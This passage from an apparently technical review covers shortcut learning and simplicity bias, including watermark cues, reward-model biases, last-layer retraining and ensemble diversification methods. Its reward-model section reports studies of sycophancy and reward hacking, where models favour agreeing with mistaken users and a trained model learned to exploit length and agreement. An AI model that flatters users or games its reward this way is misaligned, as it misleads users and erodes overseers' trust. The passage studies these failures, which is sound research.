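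*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) comes closer to testing causation. It paired a target feature with artificial cues, such as the number of spaces in a text. In six sentiment tasks, the cue's description length ranged from 0.19 to 5.6 times the target feature's, so some cues were harder to extract than the target. It found that training favoured the more extractable feature. However, the description lengths come from a small GPT-2 model, and the tasks differed in more than extractability.

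### Shortcuts in large image models

Many training photographs in ImageNet's "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) put a similar watermark on every ImageNet validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. Even CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark than without it. CLIP probably learned the same association from its training data, since LAION, a web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains watermarked cartons.

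The experiment shows that the networks use the watermark, but the researchers did not measure whether the watermark is simpler than a cardboard box. The networks also responded to watermarks with different characters from those in the training images, so they had learned something more general than one fixed pattern.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also built UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of the training images. The researchers found that models learn several shortcuts, contrary to extreme simplicity bias, and that methods which reduce reliance on one often increase reliance on another. Gradient starvation could explain the increase, since removing one cue would restore the training signal for the others.

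More recent models that answer questions about images also rely on spurious features. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from 11,225 errors that GPT-4o made on existing benchmarks and looked for those caused by a spurious feature, such as ski poles that lead the model to say a walker is skiing. They then generated images with and without each suspected feature, and kept 124 cases in which adding it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

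Fifteen models scored between 23% and 51% on the images with the misleading feature, where guessing gives 41%, and between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. This comparison overstates the effect of the shortcuts, because the researchers selected the cases for being difficult. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played no part in the selection, also scored 41 points lower on these images than on ordinary questions. The 124 cases make up about 1% of the errors the researchers started with. This is a strict lower bound on the share of errors that shortcuts cause, because GPT-4o did the first screening and may have missed many.

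Yang and colleagues did not measure simplicity. In the largest category, which made up 37% of the cases, the most visually prominent object misled the model, which suggests that the cue's availability played a role. In another 33%, the cue was an object that often accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles. Recognizing ski poles is not obviously easier than recognizing whether someone is skiing.

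Fine-tuning one model on images with some of these shortcuts raised its accuracy on unseen ones from 35.2% to 78.4%, but lowered its ordinary performance by 14%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene. It may also have learned to reject the most obvious answer, because that answer was wrong in all the images with shortcuts. This would explain its lower performance on ordinary questions.

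### Wording and format in language models

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced shortcuts to particular training examples. They studied Tülu 3, an open language model whose *post-training* data is public. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. About 250 examples in this data ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the correct response rejects the premise. The trained model also rejected true premises, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

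In those 250 examples, the wording of the question and the falsity of the claim each perfectly predict the response. The case resembles the star-and-moon experiment, and the wording is plausibly the simpler feature because recognizing it takes no knowledge of history. Training further models without these examples, or with added true claims in the same wording, reduced the mistaken rejections. This shows that the correlation in the data causes the failure. But both changes make the wording less predictive, so they do not test whether its simplicity matters.

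Formatting also affected accuracy. When Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, the model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed. A search for similar failures found many in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, output that 5 + 8 is not 13 before giving 13 as the answer. Because the search targeted the worst cases, its results do not measure how often these models fail in ordinary use. The researchers also could not confirm what triggered the failures without access to the training data.

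Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, gave each subject area its own sentence pattern (a sequence of parts of speech). They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models to complete facts such as the country a city lies in. The models were at least 92% accurate when a sentence used the pattern they had seen for its subject. With a pattern from another subject, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%, although the new sentences linked the two names just as neutrally.

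The models may not have used the grammatical pattern itself, which seems a rather complex shortcut. When the researchers filled the familiar patterns with random words of the right parts of speech, accuracy dropped to between 13% and 24%. The models therefore depended at least partly on particular words or on fluent phrasing. Experimenters cannot measure how simple the feature is until they identify it more exactly.

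### Length and agreement in reward models

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a *reward model*, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Any shortcut in the reward model can shape the language model's behaviour. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several such shortcuts.

- **Length.** They padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model chose the correct answer over a wrong one more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often.
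- **Uncertainty.** Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.
- **Agreement.** On questions that the reward model could answer correctly by itself, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took many prompts in which the user was mistaken and, for each one, compared the average reward for 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. It too found that agreement scored higher for a significant share of the prompts.

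Fein and colleagues also classified the shortcuts by complexity. They found a direction p, of length 1, in the reward model's last layer that separated answers with a feature from answers without it. They then removed that direction from each internal representation h:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

This reduced the biases for length and uncertainty in all five models, and the bias for an answer's position in three. It could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. The researchers therefore class agreement as a complex bias.

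Their test may have detected something other than complexity. They attribute the failure to agreement lying along the same direction as useful information. But a feature that occupies one direction is simple by the measure of Morwani and colleagues, even if other information lies along that direction too. So the test shows that agreement is hard to remove without also removing the useful information, which could be true of a simple feature.

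The input itself provides a better argument that agreement is complex. Length is a count of words, whereas agreement depends on whether the answer matches the user's suggestion. If there are two possible answers, coded as +1 and −1, agreement is the product of the suggestion's code and the answer's code. This is the XOR function, which LaBonte and Muthukumar used as the difficult core feature in their experiments. Here, reward models learned it as a spurious feature despite its complexity.

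Agreement can also be a simple spurious feature. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) used training data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" accompanied correct answers. On data where the phrase had a different association with correctness, an ordinary reward model's worst-case accuracy was 47%, about the same as that of random scores (49%). A fixed phrase is easy to detect, so this experiment provides little evidence about agreement that a model must infer from meaning.

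The style of a particular language model is another candidate for a complex spurious feature. Fein and colleagues measured how likely a text was under one language model compared with others, a property that depends on every word. The correlation between this relative likelihood and the reward models' scores averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. These correlations, measured on existing answers, do not prove that the reward models use style, since some language models may write better answers.

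Length is not a wholly spurious feature either, because longer answers often contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence for this and warns that correcting one bias can shift a language model towards another. In one experiment it describes, a language model trained to exploit either length or agreement came to exploit both.

All these features may also be simpler for a pretrained model than they look in the raw text. A pretrained language model may already represent the comparison between the user's opinion and the answer along one direction in its activations, whereas a network that starts from random weights must learn to construct it. Measures based on the input can therefore misjudge which feature a large model will learn most easily, and description lengths measured just before fine-tuning are more relevant.

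### Scale and pretraining

If pretraining makes core features easier to extract, it should reduce reliance on shortcuts. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argued that it does so for spurious single words, because a model trained to predict hidden words from their context learns more than one way to recognize the label. In the watermark test, the largest pretrained image models lost 3 to 5 points of accuracy, while ResNet-50 lost 26.7. But these models differed from ResNet-50 in more than pretraining. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone lost 8.7 points, although it was almost exactly as accurate as ResNet-50 on clean images.

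Model size alone has no consistent effect. In the experiments of Shaib and colleagues, switching sentence patterns lowered the score of a model with 1 billion weights by 51 points and that of a model with 13 billion by 54. On the misleading images of Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.2 scored 42.6% with 11 billion weights and 38.1% with 90 billion, although the larger version scored 5 points higher on ordinary questions.

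Fein and colleagues found that a reward model with 8 billion weights agreed with mistaken users 24% of the time, while a related model with 0.6 billion weights did so 43% of the time. Training mattered about as much as size. Two reward models that different developers built on the same 8-billion-weight Llama model agreed with mistaken users 31% and 58% of the time. For language models themselves, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a test of twelve models in which the components of sycophancy grew with capacity.

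Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the effect of model size can depend on the kind of cue. They measured how much a model favours words that have already appeared in its input. Words that have appeared once in ordinary text often appear again, so copying is a useful rule, but it fails when the earlier words are irrelevant. Across two families of models with up to 13 billion weights, the largest were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as likely to copy arbitrary words. If copying is the simpler response, greater size made the models rely more on a simple rule when the words were arbitrary.

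### Changing the training objective

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of the label given the input, and can stop learning once any feature predicts the label well. A *generative classifier* learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label, and chooses the label with the largest p(x | y)·p(y). To learn p(x | y) well from photos of birds over water, it must model the bird as well as the water. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares the two kinds of classifier on five datasets. The comparison keeps the features in the data the same and changes only how the model learns.

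Every model was trained from scratch, and its settings were chosen without using information about the shift. In the table, "shifted" means worst-group accuracy, except for Camelyon, where it means accuracy on tissue images from a new hospital. FMoW consists of satellite images.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average | Generative, average | Ordinary, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
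| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under every shift, but part of the gain has other explanations. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier reached 68.9% with balanced classes. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same trend line as the ordinary ones, so they were more accurate overall but no more robust than expected for their accuracy. The image experiments also compared different architectures, which may explain some of the difference.

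The test on CivilComments was cleaner because it trained the same transformer with different objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% with the ordinary objective and 61.4% with the generative one. Adding a second task of predicting the text without the label barely changed the ordinary result (35.4%), so the benefit did not come simply from modelling the text. However, the generative objective lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%, and a classifier that labels more comments as toxic could produce a similar pattern.

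Gradient measurements on CivilComments fit the starvation account. The gradient from majority examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier, but in the generative one it stayed about as large as the gradient from minority examples. This does not prove that the continuing gradient caused the model to learn the core feature, because a generative model can always raise the probability of an example by modelling any of its details better.

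Li, Kumar and Pathak examined the difference further with linear models. The core feature is the label y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature is B·y in 90% of examples and −B·y in the rest, and about a thousand further coordinates contain only noise. The core and spurious features each need one threshold, so neither is simpler. With σ = 0.15, ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the spurious feature until it had thousands of training examples. *Linear discriminant analysis*, a generative method that models each class as a Gaussian distribution, barely relied on it after 16 examples.

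The generative method divides each feature's difference between the classes by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, its score for the label +1 over −1 is

2x_core/σ² + 4.44·x_spurious/B.

The scale B cancels, so making the spurious feature larger gives it no advantage. With σ = 0.15, the core feature contributes about 89 to the score of a typical example, and the spurious feature contributes 4.4.

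The advantage reverses when the core feature is noisy. With σ = 0.6, the core contribution falls to about 5.6, and the generative method classifies only 63% of minority examples correctly. Logistic regression with unlimited data gives the spurious feature a contribution of 2.2 and classifies 84% correctly. Li, Kumar and Pathak found the same reversal in their experiments. The generative method gives the most weight to whichever feature varies least within a class, which helps only if that is the core feature.

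## Whether the core feature is missing or only unused

A network with low accuracy on a minority group may never have learned the core feature, or it may encode that feature in its last hidden layer while the final linear layer gives more weight to the shortcut. If extreme simplicity bias is a claim about what networks learn, it implies that the core feature is missing. Learning a missing feature requires training the whole network differently, while using one that is already encoded requires only a new final linear layer.

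### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested for an unused feature with a procedure they call *Deep Feature Reweighting*:

1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set, including the spurious correlation.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest, and record the frozen network's output for a set of held-out examples.
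3. Balance that set by keeping all of its smallest group and equally many examples from every other group, so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.
4. Fit a logistic regression from the recorded outputs to the labels, and use it as the new last layer.

On Waterbirds, the last step fits 2,048 weights to about 500 images. To limit overfitting, the researchers penalize the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and average classifiers trained on ten random balanced subsets.

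The table gives worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI is a language-inference dataset in which negation words are the spurious feature. For the last two columns, the researchers trained the network without the minority groups and used those groups only to refit the last layer.

| Dataset | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | ERM, no minority examples | Same, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
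| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets, although Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. The retraining lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps classify most of the images in that average.

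Group DRO seems to work mainly through its effect on the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained with ERM and Group DRO on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with Group DRO. Retraining each network's last layer on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points after this retraining.

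On Waterbirds, the last layer of an ERM network responds to the bird, but a conflicting background can outweigh it, so "unused" is slightly too strong a word for the core feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, ERM networks reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy with their original last layer. The logits for a whole picture were also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone.

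The researchers also reversed the task, so that the background determined the label and the bird was spurious. If bird and background always agree in training, the two tasks have the same training labels. In that case, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the bird determined the label and 36.1% when the background did. The networks therefore followed the bird on about 38% of images in one of the two groups where bird and background disagree, and on about 64% in the other. So the pretrained networks had no clear preference for the background, which fits poorly with Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that the background is the more available feature. It also makes Waterbirds a doubtful example of a preference for simplicity, at least with pretrained networks.

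### What pretraining contributes

The networks in these experiments had already trained on ImageNet or on large text collections, so they may have learned the core feature during that pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the effect of pretraining from that of the later training. The table gives worst-group accuracy after they fitted the last layer on balanced data.

| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
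|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, almost all of the success comes from pretraining on ImageNet. A network trained from scratch on the 4,795 biased images scored 6.9% before retraining and 53.9% after it, which is barely better than guessing. Izmailov and colleagues found that a larger network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same kinds of bird, reached 94% without any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

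CelebA is better evidence that networks learn a core feature from biased data. In a network that had not been pretrained, changing only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. But the core feature is whether hair is blond, which depends largely on colour, one of the easiest features for a network to extract. The spurious feature, gender, is plausibly more complex. The result shows that a network can encode a core feature while relying on something else, but not that it would do so if the core feature were much harder to learn.

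Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on satellite images. Networks with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, but convolutional networks did not differ noticeably from transformers. Weight decay mainly affected the last layer. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

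### Features for an unfamiliar domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked the same question about data from a new source, such as photographs in an unfamiliar style. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on several training domains, froze it, and then fitted a linear classifier on labelled examples from both the training domains and the test domain. They call this "cheating" because a real application would not have labels from the test domain. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to the accuracy of a network with every layer trained on the test domain, though on a few domains it was about 5 points lower.

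Pretrained features without fine-tuning did not reliably do as well, so training on the other domains had added something useful. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the linear classifier is the main bottleneck. They note that features can be enough for accurate prediction without matching anything a person would recognize as the object's shape or parts.

Their method for doing without the extra labels adjusts each training domain e before fitting one classifier to all of them:

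x′ = Σ_e^(−1/2)(x − μ_e),

where x is the frozen network's output and μ_e and Σ_e are its mean and covariance in that domain. This *whitening* gives every direction the same variance, so a feature gains no advantage from being large. In tests on frozen features, the method did at least as well as earlier ones.

### Many copies of the simple feature

If the last hidden layer encodes both features, it is not obvious why ordinary training gives the core feature too little weight. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) propose the *feature replication hypothesis*, which holds that networks represent simple features many times and complex ones only a few times.

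Suppose the last layer receives d copies of a simple feature and one copy of a complex feature, and both features equal the label plus the same amount of bounded noise. The max-margin classifier spreads its weight evenly over all d + 1 inputs, so the simple feature supplies d/(d + 1) of the logit. For a linear classifier, copying a feature d times has the same effect as making it √d times larger. Replication would therefore make the simple feature effectively larger than the complex one, and max-margin training is known to rely more on larger features.

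The researchers looked for copies of the same feature in a small convolutional network trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5 on mostly red or green backgrounds. Colour was less predictive than shape in the training data. Of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, 26 had a correlation above 0.9 with colour and only 4 with shape. Accuracy was 99.9% on images like those in the training data and 59.1% on images with random background colours.

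The number of copies doesn't fully explain how the network weighted the features. If the last layer had given all 30 units equal weight and the features were equally large, its output on the randomly coloured images would have correlated at about 0.99 with colour and 0.15 with shape. The measured correlations were 0.81 and 0.61. One likely reason is that the calculation assumes both features always predict the label, whereas colour was sometimes wrong in training. Colour also filled the background, so its 26 copies may reflect its size in the image as well as its simplicity.

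Addepalli and colleagues counter replication by requiring that a second small network T can reconstruct the hidden features f(x) from the logits Wᵀf(x). They add the penalty

‖f(x) − T(Wᵀf(x))‖

to the usual loss while retraining the last layer. In one version, the penalty counts only the worst-reconstructed feature, so 26 copies of colour matter no more than one. They proved that in the simple example above, the best classifier then gives both features equal total weight, whatever the number of copies. On the coloured digits, accuracy under random colours rose from 59.1% to 64.9%. Unlike Deep Feature Reweighting, the method needs no balanced data.

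A harder test used ten classes, each pairing one digit with one kind of CIFAR-10 photograph. Separate networks processed the digit and the photograph, and a single linear layer combined their outputs. The table gives accuracy when only the photograph is informative.

| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| ERM on the paired images | 51.9% |
| Same, last layer refitted on the paired images | 52.7% |
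| Same, last layer refitted with the reconstruction penalty | 59.1% |
| Same, last layer refitted with digits shuffled | 65.1% |
| All layers trained with digits shuffled | 88.5% |

Here the core feature is partly unused and partly missing. Refitting the last layer with shuffled digits recovers about 13 of the 37 points between the original network and the best one, and the other 23 or so would require better features. The researchers also froze the last layer they had fitted with the penalty and trained the layers below it, which raised accuracy to 68.1%. Refitting the last layer with shuffled digits then raised it to 77.4%, so the lower layers had learned more about the photographs.

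This network responded somewhat to the photographs, while those of Shah and colleagues did not respond to them at all. Part of the difference may be that the photographs had their own network here, so they did not have to share hidden units with the digits.

On five natural-image benchmarks, the full method raised average accuracy in unfamiliar domains from 63.3% to 66.8%. The largest gain was on wildlife-camera photographs from new locations (46.1% to 54.1%), while accuracy on one benchmark barely changed (77.5% to 77.6%). These gains do not test the replication hypothesis, because the researchers counted copies only on the coloured digits.

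### Where retraining falls short

Less of the core feature can be recovered as the spurious correlation approaches 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on digits in five classes, each with its own usual colour. When colour matched the class in 95% of the training images, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%. At 99.5%, accuracy rose from 0% to 80.4%, and at 100%, from 0% to 77.3%. Networks trained without the correlation reached 94.5%.

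In Du's experiment, the digit separated cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks, so the network didn't need to learn those distinctions from the photographs. Retraining could not fully restore them. Across all combinations of digit and photograph, however, the network still distinguished animals from vehicles 96.8% of the time, nearly as often as a network trained on photographs alone (98.3%).

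This pattern agrees with the theory. In the model LaBonte and Muthukumar studied, the shortcut suppresses the core feature when the share of minority examples goes to zero. If that share stays fixed, the two features can end up in separate hidden units, and a new last layer could then reweight them.

Retraining also works better on data the network has not already fitted. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a balanced part of the original training set, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, compared with 88.3% and 70.1% when they used held-out data. The network had already fitted the minority examples in the training set. On Waterbirds, it represented those examples visibly differently from new minority images, so a classifier that works on the fitted examples may not work on new ones.

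Refitting only the last layer has limits, even with plenty of data. When an ImageNet network's last layer was refitted on images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape rose from 21% to 34%. A network trained on such images from the start classified 81% by shape.

### Telling the two cases apart

Decoding the core feature from a frozen network does not prove that the network learned it from the data. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control for this using pictures that stack a handwritten digit above a harder image. They trained a network on the digits alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the harder half, which had been absent from the initial training. Accuracy was 92.5% when that half was another digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

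When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, networks trained on the full images did better than this control on all three datasets, so they had learned something about the harder half. When the digit always matched the label, they did clearly better only on the second digit (99%). For clothing and photographs, the core feature was then about as decodable as if the network had never trained on it. High decoding accuracy for clothing therefore shows only that features learned for digits also suit clothing.

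The matching control for a pretrained network is to refit its last layer before it trains on the biased data, as in the "ImageNet only" row above. Only decoding accuracy above this control is evidence of learning from the biased data. The comparison also needs an upper limit, which is the accuracy of the same architecture trained on data where only the core feature predicts the label. The gain from refitting the last layer after the biased training measures how much of the feature was present but underweighted, and the remaining gap to the upper limit measures how much was missing.

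A feature can also be absent from the last hidden layer but present in an earlier one. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares classifiers fitted to different layers and finds that earlier layers are often far more useful under a distribution shift. Some of these classifiers were competitive with last-layer retraining even though they used no data from the shifted distribution. One suggested reason is *neural collapse*, in which the last layer's representations of all examples in a class converge to a single point, erasing differences that the training labels did not require. A network may therefore have learned a core feature even if it cannot be decoded from the last hidden layer.

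## Training several models that must differ

Refitting the last layer can only recover features that a network has already encoded. To find others, researchers have trained sets of models with a penalty on similarity, because independently trained networks tend to rely on the same simple feature. The penalty pushes each model to fit the training data in a different way, in the hope that at least one relies on the core feature. Choosing that model then requires information that the training data do not contain.

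### Two features that agree in training

Suppose each input has two binary features, colour and shape, and both always equal the label (+1 or −1) in training. Every classifier that fits these data outputs +1 when both features are +1 and −1 when both are −1, so classifiers can differ only on the two *crossed* inputs, where colour and shape disagree. That leaves four possible rules: follow colour, follow shape, output +1 only if both features are +1 (AND), or output +1 if at least one is (OR). The colour and shape rules are the most useful pair, because one labelled crossed input then shows which is right.

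Teney and colleagues try to obtain such a pair by comparing *input gradients*, which show how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂, they measure similarity at an input h by

δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

where each gradient is that of the highest class score. They train all the models in parallel, adding λ times the sum of δ over all pairs of models and all training examples to the usual losses. Two models with the same outputs on the training data but different gradients will give different outputs on inputs further away, so the method needs no other data.

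In the two-feature example, a linear classifier with an output margin of 1 has weights (1, 0) if it follows colour and (0, 1) if it follows shape. The dot product of their gradients is 0, whereas for two copies of the colour classifier it is 1. As written, the penalty can also be negative. The weights (1 + a, −a) and (−a, 1 + a) give −2a(1 + a) for any positive a, but the first classifier still labels every input as the colour classifier does, and the second as the shape classifier does.

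### Disagreement or independence

D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Agree to Disagree*, compares predictions on unlabeled inputs from outside the training distribution. It trains a first model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second one to fit the same labels while minimizing

α · [−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)]

on the unlabeled inputs, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the label +. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that two labels drawn independently from these predictions would differ.

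Pagliardini and colleagues proved that, in the two-feature case, D-BAT's second model must follow shape if the first follows colour and all the unlabeled inputs are crossed. Training the models one after the other matters because AND and OR also disagree on both crossed inputs, so a pair trained together could learn those rules instead. In experiments, training both models together tended to produce more complex solutions and could miss the simplest one.

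The proof also assumes that the first model ignores shape. If that model weighted both features equally, it would give each crossed input a probability of 50%. The penalty would then be α·log 2 whatever the second model predicted, so it would not push the second model towards either feature.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make the predictions independent instead. They argue that a model which always outputs the opposite of another disagrees with it completely but may rely on the same feature. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Its loss is

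Σ cross-entropy(i) + λ₁ Σ I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y)).

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabeled data from the target distribution, which is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. The third keeps each head's mix of predicted labels close to a chosen mix p(y), which prevents any head from giving every unlabeled input the same label.

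The table scores pairs of rules in the two-feature example. Lower values are better for gradient alignment and mutual information, and more disagreement is better for D-BAT.

| Pair | Gradient alignment | Crossed inputs with different answers | Mutual information, half the inputs crossed | Mutual information, all crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and colour | 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Colour and shape | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 bit |
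| Colour and AND | About 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 0.31 bits | 0 |
| AND and OR | About 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 0.12 bits | 0 |

DivDis finds colour and shape when half the unlabeled inputs are crossed. When all of them are crossed, the colour and shape classifiers always predict opposite labels, so their mutual information is as high as that of two identical classifiers. The mutual-information term favours the rules AND and OR, each of which gives all crossed inputs a single label. The third term penalizes those rules, but it has the same value for colour and shape as for two copies of colour.

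D-BAT needs unlabeled inputs on which colour and shape predict different labels. Where they predict the same label, the second model can disagree with the first only by contradicting the training data.

### Removing what the first model used

OrthoP, the ensemble method of Morwani and colleagues, trains one network, projects the main directions of its hidden weights out of every input, and trains a second network on what remains. The ensemble averages the two networks' logits. For the data in their main theorem, the second network depends only on the coordinates that the first one ignores.

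The method can fail when both features are linear. In the two-feature example, gradient descent from zero weights gives a linear classifier that uses colour and shape in proportion to their size. All the training inputs lie along the direction of this classifier's weights, so projecting it out leaves nothing for the second model to learn from. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because its data have only one linearly separable coordinate.

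On features from a pretrained ResNet-50, OrthoP made networks differ more, but they remained similar. When two networks were trained independently on Waterbirds, the one with fewer mistakes shared 97% of them with the other. For an OrthoP pair, the figure was 85%. Within each class, the correlation between the two networks' logits fell from 0.997 to 0.938 with OrthoP. An OrthoP ensemble was also much more robust than an ordinary pair to random noise added to the ResNet-50 features. But random noise does not reverse a spurious correlation, so this does not show that either network could recognize a waterbird on land.

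### Results and the information behind them

The methods received different information, so their scores are not directly comparable. In the table, the collages are the four-block images described earlier, and Office-Home contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles. Every figure is test accuracy except the one for Waterbirds, which is worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Test | Ordinary training | Diverse training | Unlabeled data | Labels used to choose a model |
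|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Collages, photograph only | 50.1% | 61.1% | None | Test set, best of 32 |
| Gradient penalty | Biased Activity Recognition | 64.9% | 67.1% | None | Test set, best of 64 |
| DivDis | Waterbirds, no minority images in training | 7.0% | 82.4% | Validation images from all groups | 16 of those images |
| D-BAT | Digit and photograph, photograph only | 50.0% | 73.3% | Test distribution | Validation set with uninformative digits |
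| D-BAT | Same | 50.0% | 58.0% | Photographs of other objects | Same |
| D-BAT | Camelyon | 80.3% | 93.1% | Test hospital | Validation hospital |
| D-BAT | Camelyon | 80.3% | 88.8% | Validation hospital | Same |
| D-BAT | Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | Test style | Validation images in the test style |

The largest gains come from data in which the experimenters made the spurious correlation perfect. On collages, models trained with the gradient penalty together learned every block, with different models learning different blocks. The best of 32 models reached 81.8% accuracy on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing, where ordinary networks did no better than chance. This is good evidence that diversity penalties can counteract a preference for the simplest feature.

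On natural data, the gain was large for Camelyon and negligible for Office-Home. We can't tell from the Camelyon improvement which features the models learned, since nobody controlled them. Lee and colleagues also tested a more specific natural shortcut, the drain used to treat a collapsed lung, which is often visible in chest X-rays. DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and hardly changed it for patients with one (0.904 to 0.902).

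DivDis did not always help, even when the correlation was perfect. It beat ordinary training on three of four versions of CelebA without minority images. In the fourth, where the task was to recognize wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, worst-group accuracy was 67.1% with DivDis and 71.9% with ordinary training.

Training models to differ also helps less when the training data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut. On the usual version of CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% with settings chosen using group labels, but only 40.6% with settings chosen by average accuracy. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for data that several rules fit equally well. With enough exceptions, no head can rely on the shortcut alone and still fit the training data.

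Lee and colleagues' comparisons with the gradient penalty favour DivDis but leave some doubt about why it did better. On Waterbirds without minority images, two models trained with the gradient penalty reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. An ordinary pair reached 36.0%, even with the same 16-label procedure for choosing between the two models, so selection alone does not explain the success of DivDis. But Teney and colleagues recommend training dozens of models with the gradient penalty, and their method had no unlabeled images. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, 16 models trained with the gradient penalty fell to about chance on every block except the digit. DivDis with four heads still reached 73.0% on house numbers and 69.2% on clothing, though only 52.7% on photographs, but it had the advantage of unlabeled collages in which the four blocks varied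 independently.

### Dependence on unlabeled data and on the network

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied diversification methods such as DivDis and D-BAT. They found that performance is highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabeled data, and that different methods work best with different distributions and can do much worse with others.

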